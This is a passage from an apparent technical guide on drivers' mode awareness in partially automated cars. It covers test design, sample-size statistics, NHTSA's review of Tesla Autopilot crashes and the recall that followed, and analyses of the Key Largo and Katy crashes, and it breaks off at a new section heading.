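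The design is weakest if the driver never responds. After four seconds the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes at 3 m/s², but from 28 m/s it needs another nine seconds and 130 m to stop. It can stay in its lane for that long if it still detects one lane line, but if it detects neither, it will probably drift out before it stops. The designer therefore has to block hands-free driving in advance on stretches where the map or earlier journeys show poor markings.

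## How to test whether drivers know the current mode

Analysts can use a transition table and simple mechanics to identify the transitions that drivers are likely to miss, but only a test with drivers can show whether they do miss them. Researchers have not agreed on how to run such a test. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, knew of no standard measure of mode awareness in driving. Their survey of the field, *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving*, was still in progress in April 2026.

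### The steps of a test

This example uses the invented car in its original design. When the lane markings disappear, lane centring stops silently and ACC continues.

1. Choose the transitions. Take the uncommanded ones from the transition table and start with those that combine a weak signal with little time to react. For the invented car, that means losing the markings, both on a straight road and on a bend. Add a full disengagement for comparison and some stretches where nothing changes.

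2. Define a miss in advance. On the straight road, a reasonable deadline is the 3.4 s that the unsteered car takes to reach the line. A driver who takes the wheel after five seconds has noticed, but too late, so the record needs both whether and when.

3. Trigger the transition without warning. Participants can believe that they are judging the car's comfort, provided that the experimenter explains the real purpose afterwards. In a simulator, the experimenter simply removes the markings. For the swerve around a tyre, put a soft obstacle near the edge of the lane and let the driver decide to steer. An instruction to "override the steering" would give the answer away.

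4. Analyse each driver's first trial separately, because a surprise only works once. In the simulator study by Louw and colleagues, drivers were already responding faster by the third failure in a series.

5. Record the car and the driver on the same clock. The record should include the car's actual mode, the display, any sound, the driver's eyes and hands, and the car's position in the lane. An error of half a second matters when the car reaches the line on a bend after 1.3 s.

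6. Watch what the driver does for at least ten seconds. A driver who corrects the drift and then lets go of the wheel again has noticed the drift but not the change of mode.

7. Ask what the driver believes. "What is the car doing now, and what do you have to do?" is a neutral question. "Did you notice that lane centring had stopped?" is not.

Questioning drivers during stretches where nothing changes helps guard against a misleading score. Suppose a driver correctly answers "I'm steering" after nine of ten transitions, but also gives that answer in six of ten stretches where the car is steering. Most of the 90% score then comes from a habit of giving that answer.

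### Comparing the measures

| Measure | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Question during the drive | The driver's belief at that moment | The question prompts a look at the display |
| Thinking aloud | Beliefs and doubts as they arise | Some drivers say little, and talking can change how they drive |
| Interview after the drive | Reasons for an action | Drivers forget, or reconstruct what they must have thought |
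| Gaze | Whether the driver looked at the road or the display | A driver can look at an icon without understanding it |
| Hands on the wheel | Readiness to steer | Drivers also hold the wheel from habit or for comfort |
| Response time | Whether the driver acted in time | Tiredness and distraction also slow the response |
| Errors, such as steering too late | The practical consequence | A confused driver may be lucky, especially on a straight road |

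Test questions can also teach drivers the information being tested. In a chapter of *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles* (Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues, 2020), Christina Kurpiers and three colleagues at BMW point out that people who repeat information in an interview may know it better afterwards. A questionnaire before the drive could therefore improve how participants then drive. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the questionnaire to only half of the participants.

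The experimenter can also interfere with the test. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, the confused drivers in the on-road study by Wilson, Yang and colleagues often discovered their mistake because a researcher prompted them or the car behaved unexpectedly, rather than from the display. One driver noticed "having to command the vehicle to follow the lane" and only then saw that the large blue icon was missing. A prompt may be necessary for safety, but the analyst should count a prompted trial as a miss, not a slow response.

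Response time is hard to interpret when a driver is already holding the wheel, because the driver may steer smoothly through the whole transition with no clear moment of response. The analyst must then rely on the car's position and on the driver's answer about which mode they believed was active. Heart rate and skin conductance can indicate stress or mental effort, but a driver who is confidently wrong about the mode may be calm.

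### Why a correct answer can go with wrong behaviour

Kurpiers and colleagues divide mode awareness into knowledge and behaviour and measure the two separately. In the knowledge test, drivers first rate their own understanding of each system on a seven-point scale. They then describe the main features of each system in their own words, match statements about limits and responsibilities to the right system, and answer questions about the icons and buttons. They take the test before and after the drive, which shows whether driving changed their understanding. For behaviour, the researchers measure where drivers look and how they handle a steering error.

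A driver can pass the knowledge test and still fail to watch the road. Kurpiers and colleagues consider overtrust the most worrying reason, because a system that works well gives drivers little experience of the limits they have read about. Boredom, tiredness and a tolerance for risk can have the same effect. In *Mode Errors and Intentional Violations in Visual Monitoring*, Boos, Feldhütter and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 30 people during a 60-minute simulator drive. Monitoring fell substantially in Level 2 and fell further the longer the system worked reliably. Interviews afterwards showed that more than half had known the car was in Level 2 and needed monitoring.

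Plum and Shi point out that a driver with the wrong idea of the mode may still do the right thing, either by chance or because the display prompted it. This is especially likely after a partial transition. A driver who always rests both hands on the wheel will keep the car in its lane after lane centring stops, whether or not they know it has stopped.

*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes mode confusion, a mistaken belief about the current mode, from mode error, an action that would suit a different mode. An analyst who sees only the action has to guess at the belief and may guess wrongly. Suppose that 20 of 100 drivers are confused about the mode, and 18 of them look away from the road for too long. So do 24 of the 80 drivers who know the mode. Of the 42 drivers who look away for too long, only 18, or 43%, are confused. A clearer icon might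 help those 18 but would do little for the other 24, who already know the mode.

One remedy is to create a situation in which drivers with different beliefs would act differently. After the swerve around the tyre, a driver of the invented car may think that ACC has stopped too. If the vehicle ahead then slows gently, that driver will probably brake early, while one who knows that ACC is on may wait for the car to brake. A gentle bend a few seconds later similarly tests what the driver believes about steering. The driver's action doesn't prove what they think, since a cautious driver may brake anyway, but the action and the answer together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

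### Alternating between levels

For cars that offer both Level 2 and Level 3, Kurpiers and colleagues recommend a fixed sequence in a simulator. The driver practises, drives manually as a baseline, and then uses Level 2, Level 3 and Level 2 again, for about eight to ten minutes each. At the end, the road bends and the car goes straight on without a warning. The analyst compares the share of time drivers spend looking at the road in each phase. A driver who knows the mode should watch the road as much in both Level 2 phases as in manual driving. Looking away in Level 3 is allowed but not required, so watching the road there is not necessarily a mistake.

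Kurpiers and colleagues report a static simulator study by Feldhütter and others in which drivers looked at the centre of the road 89% of the time in manual driving, 51% in the first Level 2 phase and 18% in the second. When the car failed to follow a bend, only 16% of drivers intervened before it started to leave its path. Another 55% intervened as it was leaving, and 29% had still not taken over when it had left completely.

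Kurpiers and colleagues interpret the falling gaze figures as a loss of mode awareness, made worse by the Level 3 phase. The sequence alone cannot establish this, because the second Level 2 phase always comes later in the drive, when drivers may be more tired, as the researchers acknowledge. Boos and colleagues also found that monitoring declined with time anyway. A comparison group that stays in Level 2 throughout would let the analyst compare drivers after the same time at the wheel. Kurpiers and colleagues have also not yet established how valid their method is, partly because no accepted measure exists to check it against.

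An earlier study, *Does Shifting Between Conditionally and Partially Automated Driving Lead to a Loss of Mode Awareness?* (Feldhütter, Segler and Bengler, 2018), compared driving that alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 with driving that offered only Level 2. According to Kim and colleagues, its drivers made more mode errors when the levels alternated. This supports the view that an extra mode adds confusion even if each mode is simple. The effect may differ in a car that alternates between Level 2 and ACC alone, because the driver can sometimes feel through the wheel that the car has stopped steering.

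### A worked case: 16 drivers in Gothenburg

For the on-road study *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim and colleagues had 16 people drive a modified Volvo XC90 in September 2022 on a city highway with a speed limit of up to 80 km/h. All of them commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control. The car had a working Level 2 system, but its Level 3 was simulated. One person hidden in the back seat drove, and another controlled the messages on the display. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz study.

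Each drive lasted about 45 minutes. Participants used one display on the way out and another on the way back, and the order varied. The route included about eight minutes of Level 3 in each direction, with four requests to take over. Cameras recorded the driver and the controls while participants thought aloud. An interview of about half an hour followed.

| Error | Times observed | Drivers, out of 16 |
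|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off without meaning to | 6 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 19 | 4 in the text, 15 in the paper's table |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Was unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

The figure of four drivers in the second row is probably the right one, because Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) reanalysed the same drives in *Mind Over Matter* and found wrong actions of any kind in only five drivers. They gave attempts to start Level 3 in the wrong place as an example of a wrong action.

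The drivers who switched Level 2 off did so by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator. They noticed after some time but did not understand why it had happened, and some did it again. Three drivers were confused after a takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3, but it returned to manual driving. All three cases followed the driver's first takeover request, which suggests that one experience was enough to correct the mistake.

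Hand position is harder to interpret. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, drivers held their hands near the wheel, apparently to test the car. In the other nine, they let go, and Kim and colleagues could not tell whether these drivers had confused Level 2 with Level 3, misunderstood the instructions or carried over a habit. Keeping hands on the wheel in Level 3 is safe and may only show a lack of trust. But one driver who did so was still "trying to figure out the difference between the two different systems".

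The error counts depend on the coding rules. The rows above add up to 51 errors, but in the second analysis Novakazi and colleagues counted 64: 37 wrong actions by five drivers, 25 cases of mode confusion in eight drivers, and two failures to act by two drivers. In both failures to act, the car asked the driver to take over, and the driver moved their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would have given them control. The researchers left out deliberate experiments, such as accelerating to see what the car would do. They traced 24 of the 25 confusions to a misunderstanding of what the two systems were for, so most of these drivers may not have misread the display. In both analyses the researchers coded the videos together, and their high published agreement score (0.917, where 1 is perfect) applies to the interviews. If a test is used to support a decision, two people should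 code the videos independently.

The biggest gap for this subject is that nobody counted drivers' reactions to a partial transition. The Volvo could produce this kind of transition, since its Level 2 system kept controlling the speed when it lost the lane markings and stopped steering. None of the rows shows how often this happened, whether drivers noticed or how long they took. A repeat of the study could log every loss of lane keeping, measure the time until the driver looked at the display or steered, and ask the driver a few seconds later who was steering.

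The design has other limits. For safety, participants had to end Level 3 with the buttons rather than the brake or the wheel, so the study cannot show what drivers expect after an override in Level 3. Researchers sat in the car throughout, which may have made the drivers more careful. The two displays are also hard to compare. Drivers tried to start Level 3 in the wrong place 16 times with one display and three times with the other, but if only four drivers made these attempts, one persistent person could account for much of the difference. Kim and colleagues did not attribute the difference to the displays.

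### How many drivers and how many cars

Even if no driver in a test misses a transition, the true miss rate can still be high. If that rate is *p* and *n* drivers each face one transition independently, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. With 16 drivers, the limit is about 17%.

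| Drivers tested | Highest miss rate still possible after no misses |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A single miss raises the limit to 26% for 16 drivers and to 7.7% for 60. Even a 5% miss rate is high for a frequent transition. A regular motorway driver would miss 40 disengagements a year, based on the earlier estimate of 800, if the same rate applied every time.

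Small samples also leave uncertainty about how common observed errors are. Three of the 16 drivers in Gothenburg, or 19%, were unsure of the mode after a takeover request. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 46%, so the study shows that this confusion occurs but gives little indication of how common it is. Each driver had eight planned requests, so the rate per request is three in about 128, or 2.3%. Both percentages are correct, but the per-request figure averages each driver's first encounter with seven later ones.

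Testing each driver many times does not replace testing more drivers, because the same people tend to repeat their errors. In the second analysis of the Gothenburg drives, five people accounted for all 37 wrong actions. Suppose 16 drivers face ten transitions each, and the correlation between one driver's trials is 0.3. The 160 trials then carry about as much information as 160 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 43, independent trials. The 0.3 is invented for this example, but a pilot test could estimate the actual correlation.

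Comparing two designs takes even more drivers. A test needs about 200 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new signal cuts misses from 20% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. A small study is better for discovering the kinds of errors drivers make than for proving that a new signal works.

Missy Cummings, who studies how people supervise automation, tested three Tesla Model 3 cars and found that their alerts and shut-offs varied from car to car. Testers who use only one car can therefore mistake a late signal for a slow driver. Before recruiting anyone, the test team should run each transition several times in at least three cars of the same model and record when the function stops and when the signal appears. If the signal comes 0.5 to 2.5 s after the steering stops, response times measured from the signal will leave out that period of drift.

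### Which drivers, and where

Newcomers and owners make different mistakes. Newcomers are still learning the buttons and icons, and some of their errors disappear quickly, like the confusion after a first takeover request. Kim and colleagues note that the unintended disengagements in the study by Wilson and colleagues also happened early in the drives. But drivers who never find out why the automation disengaged can repeat the error, as some did in Gothenburg. Testing people only on their first drive therefore exaggerates some errors and doesn't show which ones will last.

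Owners know the controls, but they also bring expectations from their own cars. Novakazi and colleagues linked 12 of the 37 wrong actions to drivers' previous experience, and another 12 to ideas about automated cars from sources such as magazines. The survey of drivers' expectations showed that a steering input cancels different functions in different brands, so someone who owns one brand may do worse in another brand's car than a newcomer would. Owners have also experienced many harmless dropouts, so only they can show whether people learn to ignore the signal. A thorough test would include 60 newcomers, 60 people who have owned the model for several months and 60 who own a car with the opposite steering rule, for a total of 180 drivers.

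In a simulator, every driver can face the same transition on the same bend, and nobody gets hurt if they miss it. Simulators therefore suit tests of the silent loss of steering, which Kurpiers and colleagues consider impossible to stage in on-road studies. But drivers in a simulator know they cannot crash, so they may look away more. The researchers therefore advise comparing each phase with a manual baseline instead of relying on absolute figures. The 18% of gaze on the road in the second Level 2 phase should not be taken as an estimate for motorway drivers.

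On a road, drivers have a real reason to pay attention and can feel the car move, but when the markings disappear depends on traffic and weather. On a test track, drivers still feel the car move and the team can control the timing, but drivers may expect something to happen. For the invented car, a sensible order would be to measure response times to the silent dropout in a simulator, repeat the most worrying cases on a track with a safety driver, and then log natural dropouts in owners' cars for several weeks. If drivers miss the transition in the simulator but catch it on the track, the team should check whether they felt the wheel go slack, a cue that many simulators reproduce poorly.

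## How to find partial disengagement in crash records

A driver who never noticed that lane centring had stopped cannot report it after a crash. One who did notice may not remember the order of events, or may have a legal reason to describe it differently. Investigators therefore rely heavily on the car's data, which can show what each function was doing but gives only indirect evidence of what the driver believed.

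### The investigator's steps

1. Secure the data and note how the car was set up. The sources are the event data recorder, which saves the seconds around an impact, the car's longer logs, its cameras and anything it sent to the manufacturer over the mobile network. Write down the software version and settings before anyone updates the car, because they determine what a steering input cancels.

2. Recover the state of each function separately. For each moment, record whether ACC was on, suppressed or off, and do the same for lane centring. US rules do not require cars to store these states separately, so the investigator may have to infer them. If the steering motor applied no force while the car kept a steady gap to the vehicle ahead without any pedal input, then lane centring was probably off and ACC on.

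3. Put the driver's inputs, the alerts and the car's position on the same clock. Two recorders can disagree by a second or more, so match them at an event that both captured, such as the impact.

4. Find the last transition before the car left its safe path. The last transition before the impact is often a different one, because drivers brake when they finally see the danger, and braking cancels whatever was still on.

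5. Establish what caused that transition. Compare the recorded steering force with the threshold measured in an identical car running the same software. A test at the site can also show which functions were available there. After a fatal Model S crash near Spring, Texas, NTSB (2021) took a similar car to the location and checked cruise control and Autosteer separately.

6. Ask what the driver could have known. List every signal the car gave, when it gave it and where the driver was looking. Then compare what the driver did next with what a person would do who believed the car was still steering. Interview the driver before showing them the data, since people easily fit their memories to a graph.

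7. Write down the rival explanations, and for each one the data that would count against it. A turn of the wheel can be a command, a swerve or a slumped arm.

A data request that NHTSA (2022) sent to Tesla is a useful checklist for the third step. For each crash, the agency asked for the system's operating mode, the number and timing of hands-on-wheel warnings, the first alert, and whether the car detected the driver's hands at impact. It also asked for the timing of steering, accelerator and brake inputs, the firmware version, the cabin camera data and any sign of a device used to defeat the hands-on-wheel sensor. For a partial transition, an investigator should add the time each function stopped, which is not on the list.

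### Why one "on or off" field hides the transition

Suppose the hypothetical car from the earlier examples hits a barrier beside a straight motorway at 30 m/s. An investigator follows the first three steps and produces this record.

| Seconds before impact | ACC | Lane centring | Driver | Signal | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.0 | On | On | Light grip | Steering icon green | Middle of the lane |
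| 6.0 | On | Off | Steers round debris | Icon turns grey; chime | Moves aside |
| 5.0 | On | Off | Stops applying force | Icon grey | Middle of the lane, pointing 1° towards the barrier |
| 3.3 | On | Off | No input | Icon grey | Crosses the line |
| 0.6 | On | Off | Steers back | Icon grey | Beyond the line |
| 0.3 | Off | Off | Brakes | Both icons disappear; chime | Beyond the line |
| 0 | Off | Off | Brakes | None | Hits the barrier |

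A crash database might have only one field for whether the automation was on. The entry for a partial disengagement then depends on the field's definition of "on."

| Definition of the field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Any function on at impact | No |
| Both functions on when the car crossed the line | No |
| Any function on when the car crossed the line | Yes |
| Both functions on at any time in the last 30 seconds | Yes |

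All four entries are correct, but none would help an analyst find the transition six seconds before impact. An analyst who saw a "no" would probably file the crash under manual driving, while a "yes" might lead them to conclude that lane centring had steered the car into the barrier.

In its request to Tesla, NHTSA used a definition close to the last row, covering every crash in which the system had been engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began. A wide window helps in collecting cases because it catches crashes in which the automation switched off shortly beforehand. But a car at 30 m/s travels 900 m in 30 seconds, so a crash's inclusion is weak evidence of what the car was doing when it left its lane.

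Even the full record doesn't show whether the driver believed the car was steering. The driver applied no force to the wheel for 4.4 seconds after the swerve. Someone who thought the car was steering would do that, but so would someone who had fallen asleep. Video of the driver's face would help to tell which explanation is right.

### NHTSA's review of 956 Tesla crashes

The largest published set of such crashes comes from EA22-002, NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot. It began in August 2021 as a smaller inquiry into eleven incidents with stationary emergency vehicles. The agency upgraded it in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. The closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), reports that the agency analysed 956 crashes, set 489 aside and sorted the remaining 467 into three classes. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (NHTSA, 2024) gives the full breakdown.

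| Class | Detailed analysis | Supplemental analysis | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla struck something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: Full Self-Driving beta | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: could not be determined | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
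| Set aside: other vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The third row covers partial disengagement. NHTSA's label for it includes the words "Cancel AS, keep TACC", meaning that Autosteer stopped and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control stayed on.

Investigators had better evidence for the earlier crashes in the review than for the later ones. They studied the 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022 in depth, using video from the cars' cameras, event data recorders, logs and other information. For the 510 crashes from the following year, they relied mainly on short accounts that Tesla had written for NHTSA's compulsory crash reports. They had video and logs for only some of these crashes. Where these were missing, they used Tesla's list of the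 material it held to decide how confident to be in the classification. About half of the 111 override crashes are in the later group, though such crashes make up a similar share of both groups, 12% of the earlier one and 11% of the later one.

NHTSA describes the override class in detail only for the first 55 crashes. Some drivers applied enough steering force to pass the override threshold, and the car then drifted out of its lane. In other crashes, intermittent steering changed the car's heading, and the car generally left the road without first hitting another vehicle. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds after the override, which fits the earlier estimates of how soon an unsteered car leaves its lane. A device that kept only the last five seconds before the crash would have recorded the override in these 43 crashes but could have missed it in the other 12.

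The consequences were milder than in the frontal collisions. NHTSA counted no deaths in the 111 crashes and one injury in the 55, compared with ten deaths and 49 injuries in the 143 frontal crashes it analysed in detail. This may be partly luck, since a car that leaves its lane without steering can just as easily hit a lorry as run onto the verge.

NHTSA inferred from the driving that these drivers did not know Autosteer was off. In its detailed document, it says that it "appeared" that the driver "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated" Autosteer. In the closing summary, it drops the hedges and says that Autosteer was disengaged inadvertently. The investigators had good reasons for the inference, because a driver who deliberately takes over does not usually let the car drift off the road a few seconds later. However, NHTSA does not report how many of these drivers were asked whether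 they knew.

NHTSA named driver disengagement combined with Autopilot's design as the key contributor. The agency compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The other systems it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

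### Why the 111 crashes give no crash rate

The count of 111 could be too high or too low. It is too high if some drivers overrode Autosteer on purpose and then crashed for another reason. But several of the rows that NHTSA set aside could contain more partial transitions. The obvious places to look are the 131 undetermined crashes and the row of 81 that combines unrelated crashes with those in which Autopilot was not fully engaged. That row might include a car that had been running on cruise control alone for some time. Steering overrides of the Full Self-Driving beta would be in the row of 75.

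The classes also mix causes, such as a steering override, with outcomes, such as a frontal impact. A crash can have both, and NHTSA does not give a rule for classifying one that does. Crashes on slippery roads are also hard to classify, because the agency describes those cars as leaving the lane almost immediately after losing lane centring. An investigator would need the order of events to tell whether the tyres lost grip before or after lane centring stopped.

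Calculating a rate also requires a complete count of crashes, which Tesla does not have. Its cars report a crash only if they have a mobile connection and the antenna survives. Tesla mostly receives data when an airbag or another explosive safety device has fired, and NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved airbags. Dividing the 111 crashes by 0.18 would not correct for the missing ones, because NHTSA also learned of crashes from other sources, and the cars that ran off the road may have been more or less likely than average to fire an airbag.

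No one outside Tesla knows how often drivers cancel Autosteer by steering and keep cruise control on. The 111 crashes happened over nearly six years, so NHTSA learned of about 20 a year. If drivers made a hypothetical 10 million such overrides a year, there would be one known crash per 500,000 overrides, compared with one per 25 million if they made 500 million. Without the real total, the crash count is little help in estimating the risk of a single override.

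Crash counts are also an unreliable way to compare brands, because most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned rely on customers to report crashes and so hear of fewer. The agency says it looked at the circumstances of individual crashes, such as how long a hazard had been visible, rather than basing its finding on a simple comparison of rates.

Different totals from the same review have added to the confusion. AARP, the US organisation for older people, reported that NHTSA had focused on 322 crashes, the sum of the frontal and override classes. AARP said that in some of them the system "may have turned off unexpectedly". The transition would seem roughly that way to the driver, but a reader could easily conclude that Autopilot had failed by itself.

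### The recall and the query that followed

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars covered by the investigation. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) defines the defect as controls that may not be sufficient to prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer. Its description of the risk includes drivers who "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". Recall notices rarely acknowledge mode confusion this directly. But Tesla lists it as a form of misuse, even though a driver who cancels Autosteer by nudging the wheel while reaching for a drink has not misused it in the ordinary sense.

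Tesla also wrote that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall. Both statements can be true, because Tesla accepted that the controls might be insufficient without accepting how the agency had classified the crashes. The recall report therefore does not show that Tesla agreed that 111 drivers lost Autosteer without knowing it.

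The remedy was an over-the-air software update, starting with version 2023.44.30. Depending on the car's hardware, it made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers engaged it or used it away from controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

Only the first two changes bear directly on a partial transition. Tesla describes the extra controls as applying "whenever Autosteer is engaged". They may make a driver more attentive before an accidental override, but the override turns Autosteer off, so by Tesla's wording the controls no longer apply.

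NHTSA opened a query, RQ24-009, into the remedy on the day it closed the main investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists mode confusion among the problems the query would examine, alongside misuse and use on unsuitable roads. The agency had identified 20 crashes in the three earlier classes, none with a recorded injury, and its preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. The document does not break down the 20 crashes by class, so readers cannot tell from the total whether accidental overrides had become rarer.

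Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA does not say which part. It may be the single-action setting, under which a steering override also cancels cruise control. If so, the change most relevant to these 111 crashes was optional. But some cars had that setting before the recall, so it could instead be one of the updates that Tesla released outside the recall, even though they seemed to address the same concerns. NHTSA said it would consider why Tesla had left those updates out.

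A recall number does not prove that a car had the fix. Cars received the update at different times, and two cars with the same software can behave differently if a change is opt-in. An investigator needs to know the installed version, the setting on the day of the crash, and how an identical car behaves with that version and setting. Any later NHTSA decision about the remedy would be in the agency's file for RQ24-009.

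### Key Largo: a foot on the accelerator

Crash records can also contain accelerator overrides, which may leave a car steering itself but not braking. The best-known case is a crash on 25 April 2019, when a Model S went past a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

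The driver, George McGee, had switched Autopilot on. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on CarComplaints, he said that cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. He then pressed the accelerator, which lifted the limit for as long as he pressed it, and the car reached 62 mph. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that he had been on the phone to an airline, dropped the phone and bent down to pick it up. Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) reports that he told police at the scene, "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down."

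Before the trial, the judge noted that neither side disputed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the accelerator, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla argued that pressing the pedal to exceed the set speed disables some features, particularly forward emergency braking. The parties disagreed about whether the car's speed control and automatic emergency braking were still working just before the crash. A field reading "Autopilot: on" would have been consistent with both accounts, so it could not have resolved that disagreement.

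The evidence about McGee's attention is much better than the evidence about what he thought the car would do while he pressed the accelerator. According to Marquette University Law School, McGee had owned the car for three months and collected 23 "strikeouts" in that time, one of them during the fatal trip. When a driver ignored warnings, a strikeout disabled Autopilot until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had therefore received the attention warnings many times, but they would not have taught him whether the car could brake with his foot on the accelerator.

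An investigator would want to know how far the driver was pressing the pedal from second to second, whether the display told him that the car would not brake, and whether he had exceeded the limit in this way before and seen the car slow for something anyway. A driver bending towards the floor can keep a foot on the pedal, or press harder, and so hold the car in a partial mode without deciding to.

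In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages between them. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

The judge let two theories of defective design go to trial: that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, and that it did too little to make sure they paid attention. The jury could have accepted either theory without deciding whether the car could still have braked, so the verdict is not a finding about mode confusion.

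In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause and that the court had wrongly admitted evidence about the crash data. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

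Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs argued the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla urged the court in November to throw out the verdict because McGee's recklessness had caused the crash. A driver can be both misled and reckless, so the court may rule without clarifying what McGee believed about the brakes.

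### The 2026 house crash in Texas

On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Model 3 drove off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

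Commentators soon disagreed about whether the system was "on". Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had said the system wasn't engaged at the time of the crash, but his post said that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" with the pedal. The NTSB described the system as engaged and overridden. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) said investigators had found that a human was steering, although the NTSB had reported an override through the accelerator.

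The difference matters because the pedal takes over only part of the driving. Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* describes the criminal complaint, in which a sheriff's investigator explains that the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while Full Self-Driving keeps control of the steering. The complaint also gives the most detailed public sequence of events:

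1. The driver switches on Full Self-Driving after a food delivery.
2. He presses the accelerator as the car approaches a stop sign, and it continues through the junction.
3. Seconds later, on the street where the crash happens, the car signals left and begins to turn towards the next delivery.
4. The pressure on the accelerator increases, and the steering wheel moves from left to straight ahead.
5. He holds the pedal fully down for about six seconds. The car reaches about 73 mph, hits a kerb and leaves the ground.

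He did not touch the brake in the last minute. Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or interference from the floor mat.

The fourth event is the hardest to explain. Prosecutors say that pressing the accelerator made the car go straight on. But the driver might have turned the wheel back himself, which could also have cancelled the steering, or the software might have abandoned a turn it could no longer make at that speed. Each possibility leaves the car in a different mode for the last six seconds. The steering force on the wheel and the state of the steering function would help distinguish them, but neither the preliminary report nor the published account of the complaint includes either.

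The driver's account helps little. He first said the last thing he remembered was using Full Self-Driving on a different road. He later told paramedics he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and told medical staff he had put the car in self-driving mode and "passed out". Hospital tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs.

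Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, alleging that he recklessly overrode the system. They cite phone searches from the weeks before the crash, including "Tesla fsd too timid". The searches suggest that he wanted the car to go faster, and his use of the pedal at the stop sign suggests that he knew how to make it do so. Neither shows that he meant to reach 73 mph on a street that ended ahead of him. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may also press it to the floor and never touch the brake. A driver who believed that the car would still make the turn, or brake by itself, might at first press the pedal in much the same way. But six seconds at full power is hard to explain by that belief alone.

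Avila's family has sued both Tesla and the driver. According to Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026), they allege that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or accelerated by itself. If the pedal sensor was working properly, the pedal data are strong evidence against the second claim. They don't rule out the first, because a car can fail to detect the end of a road while its driver is pressing the accelerator. NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its July report. NHTSA had opened a special crash investigation, one of 46 into Tesla's driver assistance in the past decade, according to Condon.

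### The F-150 near Toledo: two accounts of one crash

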